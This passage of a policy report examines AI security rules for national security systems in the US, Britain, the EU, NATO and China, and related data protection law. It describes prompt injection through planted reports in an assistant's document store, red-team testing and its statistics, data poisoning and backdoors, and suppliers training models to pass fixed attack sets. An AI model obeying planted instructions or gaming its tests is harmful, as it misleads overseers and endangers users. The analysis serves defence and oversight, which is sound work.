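The guide is not binding. DoD organisations must get their systems authorised and choose controls from the CNSS version, but they decide which of the guide's suggestions are appropriate and feasible. The guide does not apply retroactively, although DoD wants owners of existing systems to follow it during upgrades and annual reviews.

DoD's guidance does not cover how well a model should perform, which it leaves to a separate toolkit on responsible AI. It also omits zero trust, the practice of continually checking every user and device, including those already inside the network. It hardly distinguishes between levels of classification, so the owner of an assistant on a Secret network gets much the same advice as the owner of a chatbot for travel forms. For systems handling the intelligence material with the tightest access limits, it says only that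 they must follow existing policies.

The most important omission is a standard for what counts as enough evidence. DoD concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer", so two officials could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

DoD also says that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although they should take it into account. This division of labour is reasonable for most software, but in a vision model, poor training and deliberate poisoning can produce the same symptom, such as failing to detect launchers. An official who leaves accuracy to others may therefore overlook the only visible sign of an attack.

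### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST has been working on more specific advice since 2025. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a complete set of controls and supplementary guidance already tailored from a baseline. The office in the example could adjust an overlay for assistants instead of choosing from more than a thousand entries.

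NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

- adapting and using a generative assistant or language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers.

NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop. The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, listed no public draft of any of the five overlays. The main update was a change in the project's name from "AI systems" to "super intelligence systems".

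Even a finished overlay might not be binding. NIST tells organisations they can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NSPM-12 makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems, but NIST calls the overlays guidelines, so the CNSS would probably have to adopt them before agencies had to comply.

### What Congress requires

The 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, added further requirements. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a policy for the cybersecurity of all its AI. The policy must address a list of threats that includes tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, attacks through suppliers, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and serialisation attacks (which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model). This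 list is more specific than the tables in the tailoring guide, which include "injection attacks" but do not mention those written in ordinary prose.

The policy must also cover staff training, standards for testing and auditing, and security throughout a system's life. Congress asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon's current practices work, where the gaps are, and what risks unauthorised AI software and foreign models pose.

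Section 1513 deals mainly with contractors. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers

- insider threats and other risks to and from the workforce,
- training in AI security,
- supply chains, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data,
- tampering by adversaries,
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, and
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

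The Pentagon then has to write these requirements into its purchasing rules. They protect the model's weights, source code and training data, and the methods its developers used. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which should be protected similarly to national security systems. The leading AI companies would have to improve their security considerably, since they reportedly reach only about the third of RAND's five security levels.

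Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. It set a deadline of June 2026 for a progress update but none for the framework. The framework is meant to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the scheme under which contractors show that they protect Pentagon information. On 13 July, however, the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, due to start in November, and began reviewing the scheme's burden on contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 1513 therefore relies partly on a scheme whose future is uncertain.

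Another section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), partly fills the gap that DoD left around performance. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's AI chief to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models that includes performance standards and test procedures as well as security requirements. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems, broadly those that have at least 500 users a year and would cause serious harm if compromised. The assistant with 800 analysts would qualify, and Maven surely does. Some of these systems will have been in use for years by the 2028 deadline.

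### NSPM-11's deadlines

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11, cancelled the previous administration's rules for AI in national security on 5 June 2026 and ordered replacements within 90 or 120 days.

| What NSPM-11 ordered | Who has to produce it | Due | Provision for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | The CNSS and the White House budget office | 3 September | None stated |
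| An annex on sensitive issues | Not stated | 3 September | Classified |
| Baseline AI security practices, as part of a strategy for managing risk | The director of national intelligence, the defence secretary and the NSA's director | 3 October | After review by White House officials |
| Standard methods for testing AI systems | The defence secretary, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October | After review, "where appropriate" |

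It is unclear whether any of the three unclassified documents has been published, or whether the Pentagon delivered the section 1512 report on time. Even if none has been published, they may not be late. Congress asked for the report to go to two of its committees and did not order its publication. The security practices and test methods could be finished but still under review, or in use on classified networks.

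Suppliers and allied governments can't tell what standard the United States now expects. The old rules lapsed on the day the president signed NSPM-11, before their replacements were ready. Unless the office in the example has received the new practices privately, it still has to work from the July 2025 guide.

### Red teams

A red team for an AI system tries to break into its computers, as in an ordinary penetration test, and also tries to make the model misbehave through input that the system accepts as normal. DoD recommends penetration tests for both the servers and the model, and says AI needs testing in a realistic contested environment or a simulation of one. To test the assistant, a red team could write reports containing malicious instructions, add them to a copy of the document store and count how often the assistant follows those instructions.

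An AI system can pass a red-team test and still be vulnerable. Suppose a red team plants 300 hostile reports and all of them fail. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. At a 1% success rate, an enemy who planted 100 reports would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that the enemy's reports are no better than the red team's.

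The red team would need about 3,000 reports to rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence. People can't write that many good reports quickly, so the team will have to automate much of the work while experts concentrate on new kinds of attack.

Skilled testers are also in demand for ordinary systems. Section 1507 of the 2026 defence act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain red teams and other groups that assess cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Congress presumably thought these groups were at risk. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered partnerships with willing AI companies, and these partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. It also called for a national security test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

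### Reporting incidents

If a hostile report misleads one agency's assistant, other agencies need to know, because they may have the same report and use the same model. In NSPM-12, the White House ordered new standards for reporting incidents on national security systems, including thresholds for what agencies must report. The NSA had 60 days to recommend the standards, the CNSS had another 60 to adopt them, and each agency had 60 more to change its own policy. If each step took the full 60 days, the process would end around 9 December 2026.

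Those thresholds could miss prompt injection if they were written for hackers and viruses, since prompt injection can leave normal-looking logs. NSPM-11 defines AI incident response more broadly, to include accidental loss of performance and data spills as well as attacks.

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a separate AI incident reporting programme for the Pentagon in section 1501 of its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The law firm Wiley summarised the proposal in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026). An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or materially declines in performance. Service members, civilian staff and contractors at any level could report incidents and weaknesses in confidence, and an official would track the reports and share the lessons.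 Wiley writes that no federal programme now monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

They object that the definitions are extremely broad and that contractors may be less willing to show the government unfinished models. The promised protection is also weak. It bars adverse contract action against a person who reports in good faith only if the action is taken "on the basis of that report alone", so an official who wanted to punish a contractor could look for another reason.

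The objection that the definition is too broad is partly right. A narrower definition might exclude the prompt injection case, in which the system acts outside its approved limits without any sign of an intruder. But language models make mistakes every day. If one in a thousand of the Pentagon's 180,000 weekly agent runs led to a report, officials would receive 180 reports a week, most of them trivial. The programme would need a quick way to sort them, which the draft does not describe.

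The reporting programme was not yet law as of 8 December. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the whole bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (MeriTalk). By October the full House had passed a bill and the Senate committee had its own version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December both chambers released new versions that still differed (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026).

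The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a trial of automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools typically search for sensitive data and show who can access it, which would help an agency that has lost track of what its AI assistants can read.

### Whether compliance shows that a system is secure

A system can comply with its controls and still fail against an attack. Suppose the assistant retrieves a report with a planted instruction, like the earlier one about the port, and obeys it. All five controls in the table of examples still work as intended:

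- SI-7 finds that the weights match the approved hash.
- SA-11(1) has found no flaw, because the code has none.
- SR-8 produces no warning, because nothing has happened to the supplier.
- AU-6 shows a reviewer only files that the analyst is cleared to read.
- SI-4 raises no alarm, because one more query about a port is normal.

DoD also recommends input validation (SI-10), which works well for ordinary forms, where a program can check that a date field contains a date. There is no comparable way for a program to check that a paragraph of prose is free of instructions, because the paragraph is valid text with or without them.

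The Pentagon does not seem to have replied directly to this criticism, but its guide requires more than compliance. It describes scanning as only one element of managing risk, requires rigorous testing of the model, and tells teams to give the results to the authorising official. That official can refuse approval because of a bad red-team result, even if every control is in place.

The controls also limit the damage when the model fails. In the port example, the assistant has no tool for sending anything out, and the search program gives it only files that the analyst could open herself. These limits would hold however badly the model behaved. Ordinary controls are also the right defense against thieves who rely on ordinary hacking or bribery.

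The criticism is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence rather than to drop the controls. The authorising official needs to know how often the attacks succeeded, who designed them, and what failure rate should lead the official to refuse authorisation. DoD sets no such rate. The test methods that the White House wanted by October 2026 or the assessment framework due in June 2027 could provide one.

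### Fast adoption and slow approval

A full authorisation often takes months, while AI companies release better models several times a year. In NSPM-11, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption and wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". The memo gave agencies until 3 October 2026 to change their purchasing so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) gives more weight to the parts of the memo that protect AI systems from theft and manipulation.

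The Pentagon responds to worries about haste as it did to worries about agents, by arguing that delay is dangerous too. It also describes several ways to save time without skipping the process. Under reciprocity, one organisation reuses the evidence that another has collected about the same system. Under continuous authorisation, a system keeps its approval for as long as its owner monitors and defends it to a set standard, instead of needing periodic reapproval. The Pentagon had not yet defined the criteria for AI systems when it revised the guide in 2025.

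Approving new models quickly can also improve security. A newer model may resist planted instructions better, as GPT-5.5 did in the CaMeL tests, so an office that takes a year to approve a replacement may leave its analysts using the more vulnerable model.

Reusing evidence from one use of a model to approve another is risky. A model that has passed its tests for drafting lessons-learned reports may still be unsafe for searching files about informants, because it would read different documents and could do different harm. DoD tells officials to check that the old evidence meets the needs of the new use, but officials under orders to move without delay will be tempted to rush this check.

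It would make sense for the office to spend most of its time on the parts that change slowly, such as the servers, the access rules and the connections to other networks. If those limit what any model can reach, the office can replace the model more often. It could test each new model against a large set of automated attacks within days, then have a human red team run a shorter test. The office would have to keep changing the attacks, because a supplier can train a model to pass a fixed set.

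## Security standards in Britain, the European Union, NATO and China

Other governments face the same attacks as the United States, but most of their published rules are voluntary or apply only to civilian systems. Few require anyone outside an organisation to check that it follows them.

### From British advice to a European standard

In November 2023 Britain's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advisory guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, followed them on 31 January 2025 with a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it said it would submit to ETSI, a European standards body.

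ETSI published a first version of its own AI security standard in April 2025. It became a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December after a three-month approval procedure. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles in five stages:

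| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
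| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Under each principle, ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even the requirements bind only organisations that claim to meet the standard or have signed a contract that includes it. The standard has no military exclusion, so an army could write it into its contracts.

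### Two requirements in detail

Principle 8 requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the address of each page and the date and time of the download, because people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

Suppose researchers report that somebody bought a lapsed web address on 3 March and replaced the pictures there. A developer that recorded the address and download date of its pictures can see that it downloaded its copies on 20 February, before the swap. Without the dates, it would have to suspect every picture from that address. But the records don't help with an attack that nobody has reported. Recording the address and date is also only recommended, so a developer could keep much vaguer records and still claim to comply.

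As part of a security assessment, developers must also test every model they release, and the organisation that runs the system must test it before deployment. Under ETSI's principle 11, developers should treat a major update as a new version, test it again and let customers try it first.

For example, a ministry's AI assistant might run on its supplier's servers. If the supplier switched to a model that was easier to fool with planted instructions, the ministry's earlier test results would mostly no longer apply. Early access to the new model would let the ministry repeat the tests before its staff began using it.

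ETSI does not define a "major" update. The size of an update is a poor guide to its risk, because even a short round of fine-tuning can add a backdoor. A cautious buyer could specify in its contract that any change to the model's weights counts as major.

ETSI recommends independent security testers and has a companion document on assessing compliance, but organisations do not have to hire an assessor. Outside audits are more established for two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it manages AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against either standard. Certification shows that the organisation has a working process for managing risk, but not that a particular model can resist an attack.

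### The Ministry of Defence's own rules

British defence staff also have to follow Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal directive. Its public part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory requirements. The directive covers AI from early research to disposal, including software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures and language models used in personnel work. It requires staff to review the latest government and commercial standards, which now include ETSI's, and to consider applying them even where they are optional.

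The ministry left out common office tools whose output carries little risk, giving Microsoft's Copilot as an example. EchoLeak shows the weakness of judging these tools by their output, because the danger came from the files Copilot could read and did not depend on what the employee asked it to write. The ministry's general security rules still apply to such tools.

JSP 936 does not govern MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's main intelligence agencies, which are outside the Ministry of Defence. Their detailed security rules for AI are mostly secret.

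The ministry's data requirements are stricter than ETSI's. Teams must document the provenance of all data used to train and test a system, including data from third parties, partly to make sure that no adversary has tampered with it. No commercial language model trained on web text would meet this requirement if read literally, so in practice any team that buys one will need an exception. The ministry allows exceptions if the team assesses and manages the extra risk.

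A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data. Teams must also consider whether the combined data calls for a higher one. These requirements only partly address the aggregation problem, because they set one level for the whole model rather than for each answer.

The ministry also requires teams to analyse how an adversary might poison the data or mislead the model, and to keep separate data that a different team can use to verify the results. The more serious the ethical risk, the more senior the person who has to approve the project, up to ministers in exceptional cases. The ministry must not adopt a system if too much risk remains given the evidence about it.

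### Who checks the ministry

Each major part of Britain's Ministry of Defence must send one of the ministry's most senior civil servants an annual statement, backed by evidence that an auditor could examine, so the ministry is mostly checking itself. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this work, but these officers do not test or certify systems. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first statements, describes the effort as "at a formative stage". The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified people. The summary does not give the number of systems that failed their checks, which would better measure whether the rules work.

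The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as in many respects an "ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This makes the directive's "must" requirements considerably weaker. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams.

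The rules may not yet fully affect suppliers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the requirement to keep monitoring a model had not become concrete contract terms. The Ministry of Defence's standard conditions on intellectual property cover patents, designs and technical documents, but were not written for training data or model weights. Without a contractual right to see the training data, ministry staff can't check where it came from.

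The ministry has also sped up procurement. In April 2026 it opened a three-month route for software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. It has begun testing models under realistic and hostile conditions in its AI Model Arena programme, but CSIS notes that the programme is not permanent. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that several factors are limiting both the supply of independent AI assurance and the demand for it.

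Even a well-staffed assessor would have trouble deciding what an AI system must do to pass. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services, found that the documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

### The EU's cybersecurity duty

The EU has gone further than Britain by making AI security a legal duty, though only for some systems. Article 15 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. These include many systems used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.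 Article 15 does not mention prompt injection by name, but the general duty is broad enough to cover it.

This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

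EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for EN 304 223, does not link the standard to any EU law. A company that meets the standard may have done much of the work that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires, but it can't rely on the standard for a legal presumption that it complies.

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance before sale, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment first.

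### The military exclusion and systems with two uses

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). This exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. EU countries can still set their own security rules for these systems and may keep those rules secret.

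Many AI systems have both military and civilian uses. A program that finds vehicles in drone footage could help an army find launchers and help the police look for a stolen lorry. The explanation in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* leads to different results depending on how the program is sold and used:

- If a company sells it for both purposes, the company has to comply with the act, but the army's use of it remains exempt.
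- If a company builds it only for the army and the police later borrow it, the police use falls under the act, and the police have to make sure the system complies.
- If a company sells it to the police and an army later adopts it, the army's use is exempt.

Article 15 will apply in these cases only if the civilian use is high-risk. An army that buys a dual-use product may still benefit, since the company has to secure it for its civilian customers. But once the army fine-tunes the model on its own footage, the act doesn't require anyone to check whether the new version is as secure as the old one.

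It can be hard to tell whether the act covers a particular use of AI. A police unit that looks for terrorists is protecting public security, which the act covers, but its work may overlap with that of an intelligence agency, which is exempt. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, warns that this distinction will cause legal uncertainty and says a court could later narrow the exclusion.

### NATO

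NATO's members set their own rules for their armed forces, and the alliance's public documents on AI are mostly statements of principle. Its 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use. Under one of them, reliability, members should test the security of AI applications throughout their life cycle, using NATO or national certification procedures. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of test centres across the alliance.

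NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard, which the Ministry of Defence says it supports. NATO planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023 but does not appear to have published it. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power in Germany, has written a practical AI handbook for military leaders, but its advice is not binding. NATO does not publish most of its detailed rules for systems that handle its classified information, so members may already share stricter requirements that are not public.

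Without a common test, NATO members that share an AI model must either repeat one another's checks or trust the results. Britain has chosen to do its own checks, and a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that foreign AI or data meets British policy before British forces use it. This is sensible because a backdoor in a shared model would reach every army that used it, but few of the smaller members are likely to have enough specialists to do the same.

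### China

China's published rules are more specific than Europe's, but they apply mainly to AI services for the public. Since August 2023, a binding regulation has covered companies that offer generative AI to people in China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Organisations that use AI only internally are exempt, which would include an army with its own targeting model.

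A voluntary national standard for these services took effect in November 2025. It builds on a 2024 technical document, which tells companies to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They also have to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

Unlike most Western guidance, this check gives an assessor a number to work with. But much of the banned content is political, and the check would do almost nothing to stop a backdoor. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million were poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them (4,000 × 250 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01).

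China's Data Security Law of 2021 binds government bodies. When they hire a company to run a system or process government data, they must follow a strict approval procedure and supervise the company. The company may not keep, use or pass on the data without permission, so it could not train a model on officials' questions unless the government body agreed. Under guidelines from October 2025 on language models in government offices, officials are also to keep state secrets out of models not approved for them. The guidelines warn that combining sensitive data can reveal secrets.

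Licensed assessors test China's more important government systems every year under a separate scheme for ordinary networks. The secrecy authorities oversee systems that hold state secrets, and legislators left the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Those bodies publish little about AI, so outsiders can't tell how strict the Chinese army's requirements are or how well it follows them.

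### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Military coverage | Data requirements | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract includes them | Not excluded | Document the sources of public training data | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Voluntary | Not excluded | Manage risks to data | Outside auditors, for organisations that want a certificate |
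| JSP 936 | Binding on defence staff, with exceptions | Yes | Document the provenance of all training and test data | Mostly internal |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Excluded | Guard against poisoning where appropriate | Mostly self-assessment, with later investigation possible |
| NATO's AI principles | Political commitment | Yes | No detailed public requirements | Left largely to members |
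| China's generative AI rules | Binding regulation, voluntary standard | No, public services only | Check samples of training data | Registration with the regulator for some services |
| China's Data Security Law | Binding | Separate military rules | Protect government data and supervise contractors | Annual tests of important civilian systems under a separate scheme |
| US controls for national security systems | Binding | Yes | Depend on the system's ratings | A government assessor and an authorising official |

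## Data protection law and its exceptions for national security

Data protection limits what information an organisation may collect, how long it may keep it and what it may do with it, whereas data security keeps outsiders from getting at it. Suppose an intelligence service has a charity accountant's phone records because she once rang a number that belonged to an arms smuggler. If the records are encrypted on an isolated network and only cleared staff can open them, the service has good data security. Data protection law may still forbid it to keep the records for ten years or use them to decide whether she gets a visa.

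### How limits on the holder also improve security

Most data protection laws share a core of principles, and each of them reduces a weakness of AI systems.

| Principle | What the holder has to do | Weakness it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Use data only for the purpose that justified collecting it | Aggregation, because an assistant that can't reach bank, travel and medical records together can't combine them |
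| Minimisation | Collect and keep only what the purpose requires | Memorisation, because a model can't repeat what it never trained on |
| Accuracy | Correct or delete wrong records | Poisoned or mistaken data, which a model learns from like any other |
| Retention limits | Delete data after a set time | Theft of old files, and training on data that no longer matches the world |
| Independent oversight | Let somebody outside the chain of command inspect records and logs | Misuse by insiders with valid passwords |

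In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps US government staff files, disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, some from as far back as 2000. Shorter retention would have left less for the intruders to find, though it would not have kept them out. Encryption does little to prevent misuse by people with authorized access. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general described 12 cases to a senator in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems in the previous decade, several of them to look up partners or former partners.

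Data protection principles sometimes conflict. An overseer needs detailed logs to identify an officer who looked up his ex-wife, but those logs are themselves a large store of personal data, and data minimisation would mean keeping less of it.

### The European Union and the Council of Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains all of these principles but does not apply to activities outside EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. The EU treaties leave national security to each member country. So when a French intelligence service trains a model on its own files, French law and the European Convention on Human Rights set the limits. The AI Act's national security exclusion has much the same effect.

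A separate EU directive of 2016 covers data that the police and prosecutors use against crime and threats to public security. It requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims and witnesses, and between facts and personal assessments. It also requires logs of who viewed which data. It generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously harm someone, unless a law allows them and gives the person a right to human intervention.

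Those distinctions are easy to keep in a database, where each entry can carry a label, but they may be lost when a model is trained on the data. An officer's hunch that a man was at the scene and a camera recording that shows him there can both become sentences in the training text, and the model may then state either with the same confidence.

EU law can still apply to national security measures when they place duties on private companies. In October 2020, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case that the campaign group Privacy International had brought against Britain over orders that made phone companies hand over customers' traffic and location data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. Britain argued that national security was outside EU law. The court held that EU law applied because the companies had to process data to obey the orders, and that a country may not demand such general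 and indiscriminate transfers. In a companion ruling the same day, it allowed governments facing a serious and genuine threat to make companies retain everybody's data for a limited time, subject to independent review.

The ruling limits how companies may pass data to an agency. It does not cover interception that the agency carries out without their help, and it barely addresses what a model may do with data the agency obtained lawfully.

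Convention 108+, a modernised treaty of the Council of Europe, goes further because it covers national security by default. A country may make exceptions, but they must be set out in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate. Processing for security and defence must remain subject to independent and effective review. The treaty needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had still not reached that number in 2025.

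### Britain's certificates

Britain is unusual in having a data protection code for its intelligence services. Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies to MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and contains versions of all the usual principles. Section 110 lets a service disregard most of them when this is required to safeguard national security. The exemption can remove the limits on purpose and retention, the requirement of accuracy, people's right to see their data, and the regulator's power to inspect. The service must still process data lawfully and meet its separate duty to keep the data secure.

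A minister can sign a certificate stating that the exemption is required, and a court must treat the certificate as conclusive evidence. The certificate may describe the data in general terms and cover data that the service hasn't collected yet. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. Few people will appeal, because they would first have to know that a service holds their data. The regulator publishes a record of the certificates but can leave out sensitive text.

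Other bodies oversee the agencies, with mixed results. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years without proper safeguards for reviewing and deleting it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who inspects the agencies, learned the extent of the problem only when MI5 reported it in 2019. Inspectors who rely on an agency's own account of a database will rely on that account even more for an AI model, because they can't read a model's weights as they would a list of files.

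### The Privacy Act and section 702

The United States has no general data protection law. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal records about citizens and permanent residents, but only in systems from which an agency retrieves records by name or another identifier. The CIA may exempt its systems from the duties to keep only relevant information, to keep it accurate, and to let people see and correct it. Other agencies may exempt classified records from some of these duties. All agencies must still keep the records secure, as in Britain.

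Congress wrote that definition for filing cabinets and early databases. An analyst can now ask an AI assistant which people in a collection seem to be planning a demonstration, without typing anyone's name. If staff searched a collection only in this way, the agency could argue that the Privacy Act does not cover the collection.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching their messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves these procedures for up to a year but does not approve the individual targets. By official estimate, there were 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that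 message too.

Congress let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved the latest ones in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two senior senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

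Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 of FISA before the new Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics first want a requirement that officials get a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about an American. Negotiators had not decided by mid-November whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net. Agencies could still search foreigners' messages without a warrant.

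Executive Order 12333 governs much of US intelligence collection abroad. It allows agencies to collect in bulk without naming a target, and no court supervises this collection. Under one programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days.

### Data that agencies buy

Agencies can also buy personal data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to much shorter periods. The agencies interpret the 2018 ruling as covering only data they compel a company to produce. On that reading, they can buy similar records from a broker, such as location data collected by a weather app, without a warrant.

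Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists press reports of US government purchases of commercial data. Its writer works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several parts of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon admits that it buys such data but has not said how much. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

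The agencies' own 2024 framework called for extra protection for "sensitive" data that they buy. Just Security criticized it for not listing location tracking as sensitive and for letting each agency decide what counted. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, an entry in a policy database, reports that a signed policy with requirements for approval, safeguards and reporting has replaced the framework, so some of this criticism may be out of date.

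In September 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, including some of what they spend on it. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that federal law enforcement gives the public no such account. This gap matters because the data law enforcement buys can lead to arrests.

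### The same market as a security threat

Foreign governments can buy data from the same brokers. In 2024 journalists at *Wired* and two German outlets examined a sample of billions of location points from an American broker and tracked phones between US military bases in Germany and the phone owners' homes. A foreign intelligence service could use the same method to identify the guards at a weapons store and find out where they drink.

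President Biden's Executive Order 14117 of February 2024 called such sales an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the legal wording a president uses to invoke emergency economic powers. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) put the order into effect on 8 April 2025. It restricts or bans deals that would give bulk data about Americans to six countries of concern, or to people and companies tied to them. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for university researchers, lists the six as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

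"Bulk" means different amounts for different kinds of data, counted over 12 months:

- human genetic sequences of more than 100 people
- precise locations of more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial records of more than 10,000 people.

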